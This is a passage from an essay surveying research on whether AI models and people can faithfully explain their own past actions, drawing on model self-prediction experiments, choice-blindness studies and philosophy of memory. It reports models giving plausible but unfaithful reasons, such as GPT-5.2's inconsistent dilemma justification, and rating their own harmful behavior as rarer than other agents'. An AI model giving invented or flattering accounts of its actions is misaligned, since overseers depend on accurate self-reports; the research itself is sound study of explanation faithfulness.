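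The effect persisted even when the training explanations described Llama's behavior, although the correct explanations for Llama and Qwen agreed in only 53% of cases. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but its explanations still matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's. Without the penalty, the result reversed and the explanations matched the old behavior better.

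Guo and colleagues also copied internal states from one prompt to another. Copies that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation by a similar amount (correlation 0.89). The model therefore seems to explain its answer using much of the same computation that produces the answer.

The advantage disappeared when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behavior. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they had an AI agent search real chats for surprising replies and find their causes by editing the prompt. In one chat, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. It had been misled by the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

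The researchers turned these findings into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 such questions about themselves, and trained each on the same number about the other. On well over 1,000 new questions about each model, neither predicted itself better than the other model did. Claude Opus 4.8, using only the transcript and with no special training, did about as well as any of the trained models.

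Access to the internal states didn't help an outside observer either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus three tools for reading Gemma's activations. Opus's AUC, the measure used earlier for probes, was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behavior but almost never the connection between them.

Li and colleagues had found a large advantage with nearly the same pair of small models, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their own result differs. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that a model has to learn its general habits before it can use any private information, which would take more examples when the behavior is so varied.

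### Explanations without special training

A user who asks an ordinary chatbot for a reason is talking to a model that has had neither kind of training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 such models by measuring how useful their explanations were to somebody else. A model might judge from a patient's profile whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its answer. Another model then predicts what it would say about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

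$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is one third. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in all five families, by 1.7 points (Gemma 3) to 4.3 points (GPT-5). Some models could draw on written reasoning that the outside model lacked, but the Gemma models produce no written reasoning and still had an advantage.

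The advantage is small, since the outsider's explanation was 88% to 95% as useful as the model's own. This comparison may overstate the advantage, because the outsider was explaining its own answer rather than the model's. An outsider that had studied the model's past answers might have done better. Some of the explanations Mayne and colleagues tested came before the answer, so they weren't accounts of a past decision.

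Some of the explanations were seriously misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who saw both answers would understand the decision better than someone who saw only the explanation.

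Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that a model has almost no advantage over an outside observer in predicting the model's general tendencies. They used nine existing tests of behavior, including one of how often a model drops a correct answer when a user objects. They measured how the rate of each behavior varied across situations, then asked the models to predict these rates.

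| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact questions | +0.28 |
| Average of other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | +0.35 |
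| Average measured behavior of other models | +0.53 |

The comparison of +0.35 with +0.24 is a little unfair, because an average of several predictions usually beats a single one. When the researchers compared each model's answers with the behavior of every model, the correlation was +0.27 for its own behavior and +0.25 for other models' behavior. The models did have individual habits to report. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model.

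Records of a model's past behavior helped an outside observer more than they helped the model itself. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own results from other situations, the correlation was +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, as the outside observer, reached +0.28 from the same records. Asking a model about itself consistently made the answer more flattering. For harmful behavior, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

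### Why the results differ

The length of the behavior probably explains much of the difference between these results. A model can simulate a one-letter answer in a single pass, and Binder and colleagues and Li and colleagues found the largest advantages on short answers. Guo and colleagues' effect was weakest for refusals, which appear in free text. Karvonen and colleagues mostly studied longer replies. Blandfort and Pawar studied rates that exist only across many conversations, and they suggest that no single pass represents such a rate, so the model would have nothing to read it from. The "Are you sure?" result fits this explanation less well, because Li and colleagues found an advantage on the rather similar question about hints.

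Training also matters, so null results from untrained models, such as Song and colleagues', can't show what a trained model could do. But Karvonen and colleagues' result shows that training isn't enough by itself. Training can also make what a model learns about itself out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their behavior, the models learned to predict the recorded behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved.

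The size of any advantage also depends on which outside model is used for comparison. The one in Li and colleagues' hint test had 8 billion parameters, and a model like Opus 4.8 might have closed some of the 25-percentage-point gap. The outside model also came from a different family in that test, in Mayne and colleagues' comparison, and when Llama and GPT-4o predicted each other. Binder and colleagues also paired some GPT models with one another and still found an advantage. But the close relatives in Song and colleagues' study of grammar, and the predecessor in Li and colleagues' test of features, did about as well as the model itself. The positive results are therefore good evidence that a model's weights help it predict its own short answers, but weaker evidence that this help is available only to that model.

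### Knowing a habit and remembering an act

Most of these experiments test what a model knows about its own tendencies, which clearing the conversation doesn't erase. An agent may know that it tends to delete old files but not remember why it deleted notes_old.txt.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, show how detailed this knowledge can be when there is nothing to remember. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. As Macbeth, for example, the model chose between flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights $w_i$ between −100 and +100, and the right choice was the option $o$ with the higher total:

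$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

In training, the models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. The weights were random, so the models could not guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. In new conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they would weigh each attribute, then compared the answers with weights estimated from the models' choices. The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for the same models without the training.

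Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences the researchers hadn't trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. But an outsider might have guessed many of these preferences, since they reflected common assumptions about what people like.

The models made choices and reported weights in separate conversations. This kept them from inferring the weights from choices they could see, but it also means the reports can't have been memories of a choice. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions, and Singh and colleagues note that the reports may come from stored self-knowledge. The information also isn't private to the model, since the researchers worked out the same weights by analysing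 its choices.

Suppose the model, playing Macbeth, picks a flat with low ceilings and the user asks why. If it knows that it gives ceiling height a large negative weight, it can say it chose the flat for its low ceilings, and it will often be right. But it would give the same reason if it had picked the flat only because it came first in the list. Its explanation depends on its preference weights and the visible facts about the flats, not on how it made this choice, so a fresh copy that had never seen the flats could give the same explanation.

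A model's knowledge of its present habits can even lead it to give a wrong account of the past. When the current behavior of Guo and colleagues' models differed from the behavior they had learned to explain, their explanations followed the current behavior. If a provider updates an agent between the deletion and the user's question, an agent that explains itself this way would describe what the new version would have done.

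Karvonen and colleagues came closest to asking about a particular act. They asked their questions after the model's own reply in the same conversation, and experiments had established what influenced that reply. Neither model had an advantage on these questions. But the questions were still about how often an edited prompt would produce the behavior, so a model could answer them from a general sense of how it responds to such prompts.

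To turn the comparison into a test of memory, researchers would need a cause that no one could infer from the log or the agent's habits. An ordinary conversation can't supply one that the agent could remember, because a fresh copy of the agent rebuilds the same states from the same log. Researchers could create one by editing the cached states, as in the transplant experiments. They could copy in states from a run in which a readme file had prompted the deletion, leave the visible log unchanged, and ask both the agent and an outsider what had prompted the deletion. If the agent named the readme more often than the outsider did, its answer would have to depend on the copied states, because its habits and the log would be unchanged.

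## What people remember of their own motives

Psychologists compared people's accounts of their own motives with outside observers' accounts decades before anyone made such comparisons with language models. They found that people can also give sincere, plausible reasons that had little to do with what they did.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone said no when asked directly whether it could have mattered.

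An agent makes much the same mistake if it deletes notes_old.txt because the file is at the bottom of the list, then says it did so because the file looked like an outdated copy. The real cause sounds absurd, and a sensible explanation is available.

Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence choices with the smell of the garments. They conclude that people usually explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead to it, rather than by consulting a memory of how they made it. This often gives the right answer, because plausible causes are often the real ones.

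People can fail to identify what influenced them even when they remember it. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean" and "moon" was expected to make them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. They apparently did not remember the connection between the words and their answer.

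People also report being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Of the people who watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but it had no detectable effect on any of the ratings.

The stocking study had no outside observers, so Nisbett and Wilson take the comparison between participants and observers from other experiments, mainly one by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. In that experiment, women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Different versions of the file included or left out facts such as that the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each of five facts had influenced each rating. Observers who had never seen the file said how such facts would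 influence them. The table shows the correlations.

| Rating | Readers' reports and observers' predictions | Readers' reports and the facts' actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Her sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Her flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Her intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers' reports closely matched the observers' predictions, whether or not the reports were right. Both groups were accurate about intelligence, probably because everyone learns that good grades are supposed to indicate it. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers now apply essentially the same test to language models.

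However, each correlation compares group averages for only five facts. If the spilled coffee had made some readers like the applicant more and others like the applicant less, and all of them knew it, the averages would have hidden their self-knowledge.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

People who chose stockings might have had some trace of what influenced them, but split-brain patients can have none. These patients have had the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain cut to treat severe epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga tested such patients by showing words or pictures to one half at a time. In a well-known case, an instruction to walk was shown to a patient's right half, which could not speak. The patient got up and, when asked where he was going, said he was going to get a Coke. The speaking half of his brain had registered that he stood up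 but had not received the instruction.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues, in a summary by Peters, that for all we know everyone is in this position and only has the impression of observing their own intentions. Generalizing from this case to everyone is a large step, because the surgery cut the route by which the reason would normally have reached speech. The case more closely matches an agent that can still see what it did after the software has removed its written reasoning.

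In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) led people with no such injury to invent reasons. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

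Excluding two people who saw through a clumsily performed trick, there were 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time, and at most 26% even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

Participants' explanations of the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real choices. Some were certainly invented. In one of Johansson and colleagues' examples, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman received a photograph of a dark-haired one and gave the dark hair as the reason for the choice.

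But other explanations must have drawn on some memory of the original choice. Someone who had not noticed the swap might hold a photograph of a solemn face and say they had chosen her because she smiled. Nobody would infer that from the photograph. Similarly, Afendulev and colleagues' models said that "Tokyo" had come from the document, although the document now described Ottawa.

The closest equivalent for models is Lindsey's experiment, which inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response. But Claude usually said it had not intended the word, unless Lindsey had also altered its internal states.

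Some people may notice a swap and say nothing. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which people were more likely to report a swap when the experimenter seemed less reliable. They may have watched more closely, or been less inclined to assume the mistake was their own. Johansson and colleagues also have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps if told to look for them. The low detection rates come from people who had no reason to be suspicious, so they don't establish the limit of what people could remember.

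### What the experiments can show

In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had used inappropriate statistical tests, defined causality incorrectly and stated their argument in a form that no evidence could refute.

The last objection has some force. Nisbett and Wilson treat a wrong report as evidence that people lack access to their mental processes, and a right one as a lucky application of a general theory. They also explain in advance why a person might do better than observers, a result that would otherwise seem to prove them wrong. For example, someone who knows that they hate being slapped on the back by strangers may explain their annoyance better than an observer could. Nisbett and Wilson call this access to "content", meaning private facts, rather than to the process that produced the annoyance. They don't distinguish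 the two clearly enough to say what access to a process would look like.

Smith and Miller also suspected that the argument served to protect a theory. Nisbett and Wilson relied partly on older experiments in which people's behavior changed but their reports did not. In one, people who were afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while listening to a steady heartbeat they believed was their own. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, but they did not report less fear. According to the theory behind the experiment, they had inferred from the heartbeat that snakes didn't frighten them much. If people can't report such inferences, the lack of reports isn't evidence against the theory, but it's also possible that the participants never made the inference.

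*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) raises a problem with the design. The experimenters learned what an influence did by comparing groups of people. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never read the version of the file without it, so she had no memory of the difference it made and had to speculate when asked how much it had affected her rating. People also have to speculate when asked how they would have reacted in other circumstances.

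A recent defence of introspection, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that critics have confused a decision with its causes. On this view, a shopper might correctly report having compared the stockings and found one pair smoother, without knowing that its position had made it seem smoother. This supports people's reports of their decisions, but the owner of the deleted file wants to know what caused the deletion, which such a report could leave out.

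### When people's reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon proposed a model of memory that predicts which reports to trust. People can report what they have attended to while it is still in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items. Some of what they attended to passes into long-term memory, where it is harder to find and easier to confuse with something else. People have to infer anything they never attended to.

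Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head may be able to report having reached 315 on the way to 765, because they had to hold that number in mind, but someone who adds 3 and 4 has no steps to report. With practice, more of a task becomes automatic in this way. Claude's wrong account of how it added 36 and 59 is less strange than it looks, since people can't observe how they retrieve simple sums either.

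Reports made during a task can be very accurate. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, which Ericsson and Simon review, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another experiment, people gave reasons that fitted where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. The second result is weaker evidence of accuracy, because people who could see where the card went could have worked out a reason that fitted.

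The two sides interpret a 1931 experiment differently. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they usually thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint when he questioned them. Ericsson and Simon reply that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention it. Those who didn't had experienced the solution as a single step, so they may have attended to the hint too briefly to remember it.

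That explains the omissions well, but not another of Maier's results. He first showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and the swinging cord had not.

Ericsson and Simon also blame delay for many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected. Delay can't explain all of them, since Nisbett and Wilson questioned people in their own studies within seconds or minutes. The wording of the questions may matter more. If an experimenter asks whether someone used a particular intermediate goal, a "yes" is weak evidence that they remember using it, because the question supplies the answer. An unprompted description of the goal is much harder to explain without memory. The owner of the deleted file would learn more from asking "What led you to delete it?" than "Did you delete it because of the readme?"

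Careful questioning can improve people's answers a good deal. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some choices an expert guided people through describing how they had chosen. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of their decision processes but can gain access to them through specific mental acts.

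The first half of this conclusion is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson, but the detection rate is not enough to support the second half. To spot a swap, a person only has to remember which face they chose, not what made them choose it. Describing the choice in detail could easily help them remember the face even if the reason they give is wrong. Similarly, someone guided through the stocking choice might remember the pair perfectly without mentioning its position.

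People do better at reporting how heavily they weigh different factors. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review of older studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, which compared the weights people said they used with weights calculated from their judgements. Almost all the studies found at least some agreement, though the review emphasized the discrepancies. They attribute the agreement to training, since a stockbroker has learned how much a company's earnings ought to matter and could have stated the rule before seeing any stocks. They suggest also asking stockbrokers about a colleague's weights, to see whether their answers about themselves are more accurate.

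More recently, Adam Morris and colleagues found that people could report fairly accurately how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing between options. As with the weights that Plunkett and colleagues trained into GPT-4o, these reports show knowledge of a habit rather than memory of a particular choice.

### A person and an agent who delete the same file

Suppose a human assistant had tidied the folder and deleted notes_old.txt. If the owner immediately asks why, the thought behind the deletion may still be in the assistant's short-term memory, but it probably won't be by the end of the week.

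*This is the person you selected* (2014) suggests that people are less likely to notice a false report of their own decision after a delay. Participants decided whether they recognised a face and then had to justify a decision that was sometimes not the one they had made. When they saw the false decision immediately, they failed to notice it at the time in 32% to 35% of cases. After 48 hours, they failed in 68%. These figures come from separate experiments, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

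If an AI agent has the same weights and the same text, waiting a month to question it makes no difference. But the software may remove the agent's written reasoning as soon as the owner asks a question.

The assistant can also report only what they attended to. If they thought "there's a newer copy", they may remember it, but if they deleted the file out of habit, there may be nothing to remember. An agent's cached states may keep traces of influences that a person would never have noticed, although Wu and Shomali's models mostly failed to use them. Putting the reason into words at the time helps both the assistant and the agent.

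A person's memory of a reason can change as well as fade. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, as people forget the actual circumstances and fill in likely ones. Johansson and colleagues mention work, unpublished at the time, in which receiving the wrong photograph changed people's later preferences. An assistant who says that the file was outdated might therefore come to remember it that way.

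In an ordinary transformer, a wrong explanation doesn't change the states cached for the delete command, but it stays in the context, and the agent may repeat it the next time someone asks.

The greatest difference is in what an outside record can restore. A recording of the screen would show everything the assistant clicked and might help them remember, but it could not replace a forgotten thought. The assistant may also remember things no recording contains, such as having looked at the date and not the name, or having meant to archive the file instead of deleting it. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about what they themselves attended to and intended.

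The agent has no private memory of this kind, since a fresh copy with the same weights can recompute its stored states exactly from the full log. If the software has cut part of the text and recomputed the states, the agent doesn't keep even the vague recollection a person might have of the missing part.

The same property lets an engineer check the agent's explanation in a way that psychologists can't check a person's. A person can choose between the same stockings for the first time only once, so Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different people, and they could not say whether position had decided any one person's choice. An engineer can move notes_old.txt to the top of the list and rerun the agent from before it listed the files. If the agent now usually keeps notes_old.txt and deletes whichever file is at the bottom, the order of the list decided which file it deleted, even if the agent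 still says that the file looked like an outdated copy.

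## The argument that every explanation after the fact is a reconstruction

Some people conclude from the evidence about human memory that an agent's invented reasons are nothing special. On this view, everyone reconstructs their reasons, and the agent only does it more visibly. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To remember anything, a mind has to build a new representation of it.
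2. It builds this representation from present cues and general knowledge.
3. So nobody, person or machine, has privileged access to a past reason.

The premises draw on work by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett and the philosophers Peter Carruthers, Daniel Dennett and Kourken Michaelian. Each defends something close to one of the premises, but their work supports the conclusion less than one might expect.

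### Bartlett's folk tale

Bartlett asked people to read an unfamiliar folk tale, *The War of the Ghosts*, and write it out later from memory. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. In 1932 he concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction", which people build from their attitude towards a mass of past experience and from "a little outstanding detail". He added that remembering is hardly ever exact.

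Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's experiments show only that remembering is more schematic than people usually admit. Textbooks often credit him with the stronger discovery that memory is inherently unreliable. Ost and Costall suspect that he overstated his case because he was a new professor with a reputation to establish. He also reported that a woman could recall two proper names from a story about ten years after first reading it, and wrote that such recall looks like "the direct re-excitation of certain traces". In 1968 he denied having implied that literal retrieval was impossible, and said only that it needed special conditions.

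Those two names make it harder to use Bartlett to support the conclusion. A reader might guess from general knowledge that a story about ghosts and war probably contains a battle, but not what anyone in it was called. The woman must have remembered something from her reading, however much of the rest she reconstructed. Wagoner, in *The Constructive Mind*, likewise notes that Bartlett thought construction worked together with retention of the past, rather than inventing out of nothing.

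### Carruthers and inner speech

Carruthers's theory, unlike Bartlett's, also covers what people are thinking now. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive…* (2011), a summary of his book *The Opacity of Mind*, he proposes that people use a single faculty to work out what other people think and what they themselves think. This faculty has no direct access to beliefs or decisions. It receives only sensory material, such as what people see and hear themselves do, which it has to interpret.

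Much of Carruthers's evidence comes from studies of people who argue against their own opinions. When students write in favour of higher tuition fees, those who believe they chose freely to do so later report less opposition to the fees, while those who think they had little choice do not. Carruthers thinks the first group feel bad about what they wrote and choose the questionnaire answer that relieves the feeling. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse.

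However, the sensory material includes inner speech and mental images, which nobody else can observe. If you silently say "that file is out of date" before you delete it, you have evidence about your reason that someone watching the screen lacks, even if you have to interpret the sentence.

The philosopher Alex Byrne makes a more general version of this point in his review of Peter Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Byrne calls access privileged if people's beliefs about their own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than their beliefs about other people's. This doesn't depend on whether they form those beliefs by interpretation. People who interpret their own behavior could still do better than an observer because they can get the relevant information more easily, and people with direct access could use it badly. Byrne concludes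 that Carruthers's theory is compatible with a good deal of privileged access, though Carruthers warns that more evidence doesn't always make people more reliable.

A language model's written reasoning is the closest thing it has to inner speech, and a developer can sometimes read it. Any evidence that only the model can use would have to be in its internal states.

Carruthers has a good objection to the view that people sometimes read their thoughts directly and sometimes interpret them. He says that nobody has given a principled account of when they do each that fits all the data. With a language model, researchers can at least investigate this case by case, by changing the stored states and seeing which reports change. The results so far suggest that models do both, since their reports of where an answer came from followed the transplanted states, while their explanations of other behavior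 often seem to come from general knowledge.

### Dennett and the missing original

Dennett's view raises a different problem for access, which is that there may have been no definite original to remember. He set out his Multiple Drafts model in a 1991 book and defended it in a paper with Kinsbourne. They argue that there is no single place in the brain where everything comes together to be experienced. Different parts of the brain settle different details at different times, and other processes keep revising the results. What a person reports therefore depends partly on when someone asks. A person asked the next day may have no account left, or only one that they have "rationally reconstructed".

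In one illusion they use as an example, two small spots of different colours flash one after the other, a short distance apart. People see a single spot that moves across and abruptly changes colour on the way. The brain can't supply the new colour before it has registered the second spot, so it must construct the middle of the movement afterwards. It may edit the experience before the person has it, or edit the memory immediately afterwards. *Dennett: Consciousness*, an online summary of the debate, gives an everyday version in which you remember a passing woman as wearing glasses when she wore none. You may have seen glasses that weren't there, or seen her correctly and misremembered a moment later. According to *Dennett's Multiple Drafts Theory of Consciousness*, Dennett concludes that on a small time scale there is no difference in principle between revising a perception and revising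 a memory.

This conclusion is controversial, but even if it is right, it concerns what people experience over fractions of a second, whereas the owner of the deleted file is asking what caused the deletion. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that events in the brain have definite times and places, and that some of them leave traces that affect later reports. Similarly, the ending "_old" either raised the score of the delete command in the agent's computation or did not, even if no single story about the agent's "thinking" is correct.

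Their model does suggest that the agent, too, could oversimplify its reasons afterwards. If several influences were active and none had become decisive before it wrote the command, the agent would be wrong to say later that it had one settled motive, although it could still be right about the influences.

### Michaelian and remembering as imagining

Michaelian (2016), in *Mental Time Travel*, treats remembering as a kind of imagining. On this theory, a person remembers an episode if a properly working system in their mind represents it while aiming to simulate an episode from their own past. The representation doesn't have to come from the original experience. *Mental time travel and disjunctivism* notes that Michaelian doesn't even require the person to have experienced the episode, although they usually will have.

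Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory*, explain how someone might arrive at such a view. Many experiences can contribute to one stored trace, and many traces can contribute to one memory. What a person recalls about a dinner may come mostly from that dinner or mostly from similar evenings, and in some cases none of it comes from that dinner. If the same mental process produces all of these memories, it seems arbitrary to say that the person is no longer remembering once that dinner contributes nothing.

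Michaelian had earlier defended a compromise, under which at least some content must come from the original experience but the mind can add more. The later theory drops that requirement. Under it, remembering doesn't require a trace, but traces can still contribute, and the argument about dinners assumes that they often do.

The simulation theory is mainly about what counts as remembering. If we extended it to machines, an agent that correctly worked out its motive from the file names might count as remembering it. The owner would still want to know whether the agent would have given the same motive if it had deleted the file for some other reason.

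### Built, but from what?

The argument therefore needs a stronger second premise, that a mind builds its account *only* from present cues and general knowledge that other people could also have. Without "only", the conclusion doesn't follow, because a trace of the event might also shape the account.

The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared remembering to reconstructing a dinosaur from a few bone chips. Ost and Costall point out that the implications of this comparison depend on what one takes the chips to be. A museum skeleton may be mostly plaster, and the people who made it relied heavily on what they knew about other dinosaurs. But if the chips really came from this animal, they limit what the skeleton can look like, and different chips would have led to a different skeleton. Someone who knew just as much about dinosaurs but had never seen the chips could have made the same skeleton only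 by luck.

Whether an explanation is only a reconstruction is a factual question, and the answer may vary between explanations. The transplant experiments refute the claim for one kind of report, since the models' answers changed while every visible word stayed the same. The claim may well be true of an agent that explains a deletion after the software has removed its written reasoning. We can't determine from general facts about memory which of these cases an ordinary explanation resembles.

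### Kent, Gray and the causal theory

A trace can play some part in an account without the account being a memory. C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher tried to say what the right part is in their 1966 paper *Remembering*. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out its three conditions. A person remembers something if:

1. they now represent it, within certain limits of accuracy;
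2. they observed it at the time or, if it was private, such as an itch, it was theirs;
3. their past experience of it helped to produce a state, or a series of states, which in turn helped to produce the present representation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this causal theory as influential and says that research on how people construct memories has intensified the debate over it. The third condition rules out lucky guesses, so someone with total amnesia who invents a story that happens to match their past exactly is not remembering it.

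But Martin and Deutscher saw that a causal connection to a past event was not enough for remembering it. In one of their cases, Kent tells his friend Gray about an accident he was in. A second accident then wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Later, Gray tells him what happened, and Kent can describe the first accident again. He was there, his description is accurate, and the accident is one of its causes, because without it Gray would have had nothing to tell him. Even so, Kent does not remember the accident, because he has only relearned what happened from Gray.

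Martin and Deutscher therefore added that the experience must leave a trace that still produces the recollection when someone prompts the person. Even heavy prompting is allowed. Kent is remembering if Gray's story makes the accident start to come back to him, so that he can say more than Gray told him, but not if he can only repeat what Gray said. They also required the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the thing remembered, which Sutton and Windhorst take to mean that it has at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. Many later philosophers have dropped or loosened this requirement.

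Two further cases show that the location of the trace doesn't matter. A student who can't memorise chemical formulas burns them into his palm with a hot needle and reads them by touch during the exam. The record never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he inscribed, not what he read in the book. Martin and Deutscher also imagine creatures who receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing without it. While connected to the box, they remember as we do, without asking it questions, so the theory counts this as memory even though the box was made in a factory.

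Sutton and Windhorst think the theory fits badly with the constructive side of memory. Suppose a witness sees a green car in poor light and remembers it as blue. A friend mentions that it was green, and the witness later recalls a green car. The memory is now more accurate, but the correct color came from the friend. An account can therefore become more accurate while depending less on the event. The same could happen to an agent that corrected its explanation after an engineer told it what was in the log.

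### Cached states, recomputed states and reread reasoning

Martin and Deutscher's theory is about people and doesn't transfer perfectly to software. It is most useful for separating three situations in which an agent might explain why it deleted notes_old.txt.

Suppose the service has kept the cached states since the deletion. The agent's processing at the time produced them, and if they now help produce a correct explanation, the agent meets the three conditions about as well as anything without a brain could. The states can be in a server's memory, since the creatures' box is also outside their bodies. But the explanation has to draw on them. If the agent ignores them and infers its motive from the file names, it is like someone who has a memory but guesses instead.

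Martin and Deutscher also allow that a trace can be a genuine cause even if the person would have reached the same result without it. An agent might read its motive from the cached states even though it could have inferred the motive just as easily from the file names. So an outsider's giving the same explanation doesn't show that the agent was reconstructing.

Suppose the service has discarded the cache and recomputes it from the text when the user asks. The new states match the old ones, apart from rounding, because the same text and weights produced both, but the old states did not produce the new ones. The earlier run contributed only what it wrote, such as the delete command. On a strict reading, the causal theory implies that the agent doesn't remember the processing it didn't write down.

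The text and weights together can't be the trace, because the theory requires the deletion to have produced the trace, and the weights and the user's request existed before the deletion.

This has the odd result that whether the agent "remembers" would depend on whether a company had discarded a cache to save memory, even though its explanation would be the same word for word either way. The distinction matters to the owner of the file only when the original states contained something that the text doesn't determine, such as an injected concept.

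The theory also does not settle who is remembering. A fresh copy of the agent can rebuild the states as well as the original can. The theory requires that the experience was the rememberer's own, and the copy meets this condition if every run of the same weights counts as one individual, but not if the copy counts as a different individual. Sutton and Windhorst mention that philosophers have long argued over whether one person could in principle have another's memories. With software, this would happen routinely.

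Finally, suppose the agent still has its written reasoning and reads there that notes.txt had replaced notes_old.txt. This case resembles Kent's. The agent's earlier processing produced the line, and the line produces the explanation. If the agent can only repeat what the line says, it has relearned its reason. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl similarly argues that if someone reading an old diary entry really remembers the event, something other than the entry must enable them to represent it.

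But one could also compare the line to the metal box. Sutton and Windhorst discuss Andy Clark's suggestion that a person with early Alzheimer's disease might remember by means of a notebook if they used it so automatically that they no longer had to look something up and then interpret it. The line of written reasoning is part of the agent's context, and the agent processes it like everything else there, without opening it as a separate step. The causal theory doesn't clearly settle which comparison is right.

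The example of the student's palm shows why the choice between them may matter less than it seems. Even if the agent does remember the line, it remembers only what it wrote. If it deleted the file because of the file's place in the list, and the line about notes.txt was a rationalisation from the start, the agent will give the wrong reason even though it recalls the line perfectly.

### Standing by a reason

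The discussion so far treats a person who gives a reason as a kind of witness, reporting well or badly on something that happened earlier. Another reply to the reconstruction argument rejects that picture. It comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957, and Richard Moran developed it in 2001.

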